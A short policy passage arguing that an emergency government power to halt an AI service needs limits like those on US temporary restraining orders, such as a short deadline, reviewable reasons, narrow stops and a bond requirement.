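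A power to freeze needs limits of its own. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. This deadline restricts abuse, but a judge may have to decide whether to extend the order before the facts are much clearer. Similar limits would suit an emergency power over AI: a short deadline, written reasons that a judge can test, in private if necessary, and a narrower stop wherever the technology allows one. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, far fewer people would have lost access.

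A bond discourages private plaintiffs from seeking an order they do not deserve. The federal court rule that requires one exempts the US government, so the party with the most power to stop others from acting does not have to put up money in case it is wrong.
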